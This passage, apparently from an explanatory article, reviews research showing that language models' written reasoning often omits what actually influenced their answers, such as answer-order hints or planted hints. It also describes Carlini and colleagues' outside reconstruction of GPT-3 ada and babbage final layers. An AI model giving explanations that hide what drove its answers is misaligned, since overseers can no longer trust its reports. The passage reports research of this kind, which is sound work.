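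In this example, Haiku gave its explanation after its answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Miles Turpin and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations written before the answer, using text-davinci-003 and an early version of Claude. In one experiment, the researchers rearranged the worked examples so that the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their written reasoning gave other grounds for A and almost never mentioned the pattern. Across 13 tasks, hints like this lowered average accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

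Models trained to reason at length also often leave out what influenced their answers. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Written steps can still affect a model's answer. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting a mistake, then checking whether the answer changed. The model relied heavily on its written steps in some tasks and mostly ignored them in others. The steps probably matter most on problems that the model can't solve in one go, such as the maths problems on which LaMDA gained nothing from writing dots instead of steps. GPT-3's written solutions are therefore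 reasonable evidence that it used intermediate results on multi-step problems, but its explanations of its jokes are poor evidence of how it came up with them.

### GPT-3's own parameters

Tracing how a model produced an answer requires its parameters, and there is no public record of OpenAI releasing GPT-3's. The company did publish those of GPT-2, whose largest version was one of the 46 models in Studdiford and Lupyan's study. Microsoft licensed GPT-3 in September 2020, but that didn't give independent researchers access to its parameters.

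In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, working from outside OpenAI, reconstructed the final layers of two smaller GPT-3 models, ada and babbage, from their replies to carefully chosen queries. The final layer is a small part of the model that converts its internal state into a score for each possible next token. It doesn't reveal how the earlier layers produced that state, and any reasoning would have taken place in those earlier layers.

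Researchers can study similar models instead. Meta built OPT-175B in 2022 to be roughly comparable to GPT-3 and gave researchers its parameters on request. Finding a mechanism in OPT would make it more likely that GPT-3 had it too. But two models can reach the same answer in different ways, especially if they learned from different text. Even one model can use two routes to a single answer, as Haiku did with a question about Dallas.

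For now, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-3 added numbers by a general method, or whether it had already represented a punchline internally when it began a joke. Even the original parameters would not be enough to explain some of the famous transcripts. Turner's Stephen Hawking ran on AI Dungeon's modified version of GPT-3, so tracing "Because... gravity... duh" would require that version's parameters and the exact text the game sent it.
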